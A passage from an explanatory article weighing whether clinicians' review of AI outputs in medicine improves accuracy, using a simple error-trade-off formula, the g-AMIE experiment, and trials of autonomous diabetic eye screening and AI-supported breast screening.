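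The arithmetic explains how this can happen. Let A be the share of outputs that are right, f the share of wrong outputs the reviewer fixes, and s the share of right outputs she spoils. Review improves accuracy only if

(1 − A) × f > A × s

If the AI is right 70% of the time and the reviewer fixes a third of its errors, she can make up to 14% of its correct outputs wrong before she introduces more errors than she fixes. If the AI is right 95% of the time and she still fixes a third of its errors, the limit is under 2%. In Google's g-AMIE experiment, physicians' edits improved four diagnoses and worsened 13. But this calculation treats all errors as equal. A reviewer who orders a few unnecessary tests but catches one missed heart attack may be well worth having.

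Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations. Two of them also have a financial interest, since Neal Khosla runs Curai Health and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians hold that AI should support physicians' judgment, not replace it. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in a *BMJ* journal, accepts that on complex reasoning tasks AI alone can beat physicians who use it, but adds that such tests don't capture the breadth or depth of clinical practice.

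Defenders of review can reply that clinicians catch many errors, as with the electrocardiograms, and that a weak check may still be better than none. Anyone who wants to remove review should first show that the system is safe without it. This has been shown for some narrow tasks. Sánchez describes a trial of a system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease, with no specialist checking the result. Among 900 people, it detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without the disease, which met the targets set in advance.

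A Swedish trial of breast screening, also in Sánchez's review, supports reducing human review without removing it. The trial included 105,934 women, and radiologists still made the final decisions. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. AI support cut the reading workload by 44%, to the equivalent of about 1.1 readings per woman, and cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

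AI-drafted notes and messages would need the same kind of evidence. To be 95% confident that serious harm follows fewer than one in 1,000 unreviewed drafts, a hospital would have to follow about 3,000 of them and find no such harm. Its logs probably already contain thousands of drafts that clinicians signed too quickly to have read, so it could start by finding out what happened to those patients and may not need to stop anyone from reviewing.
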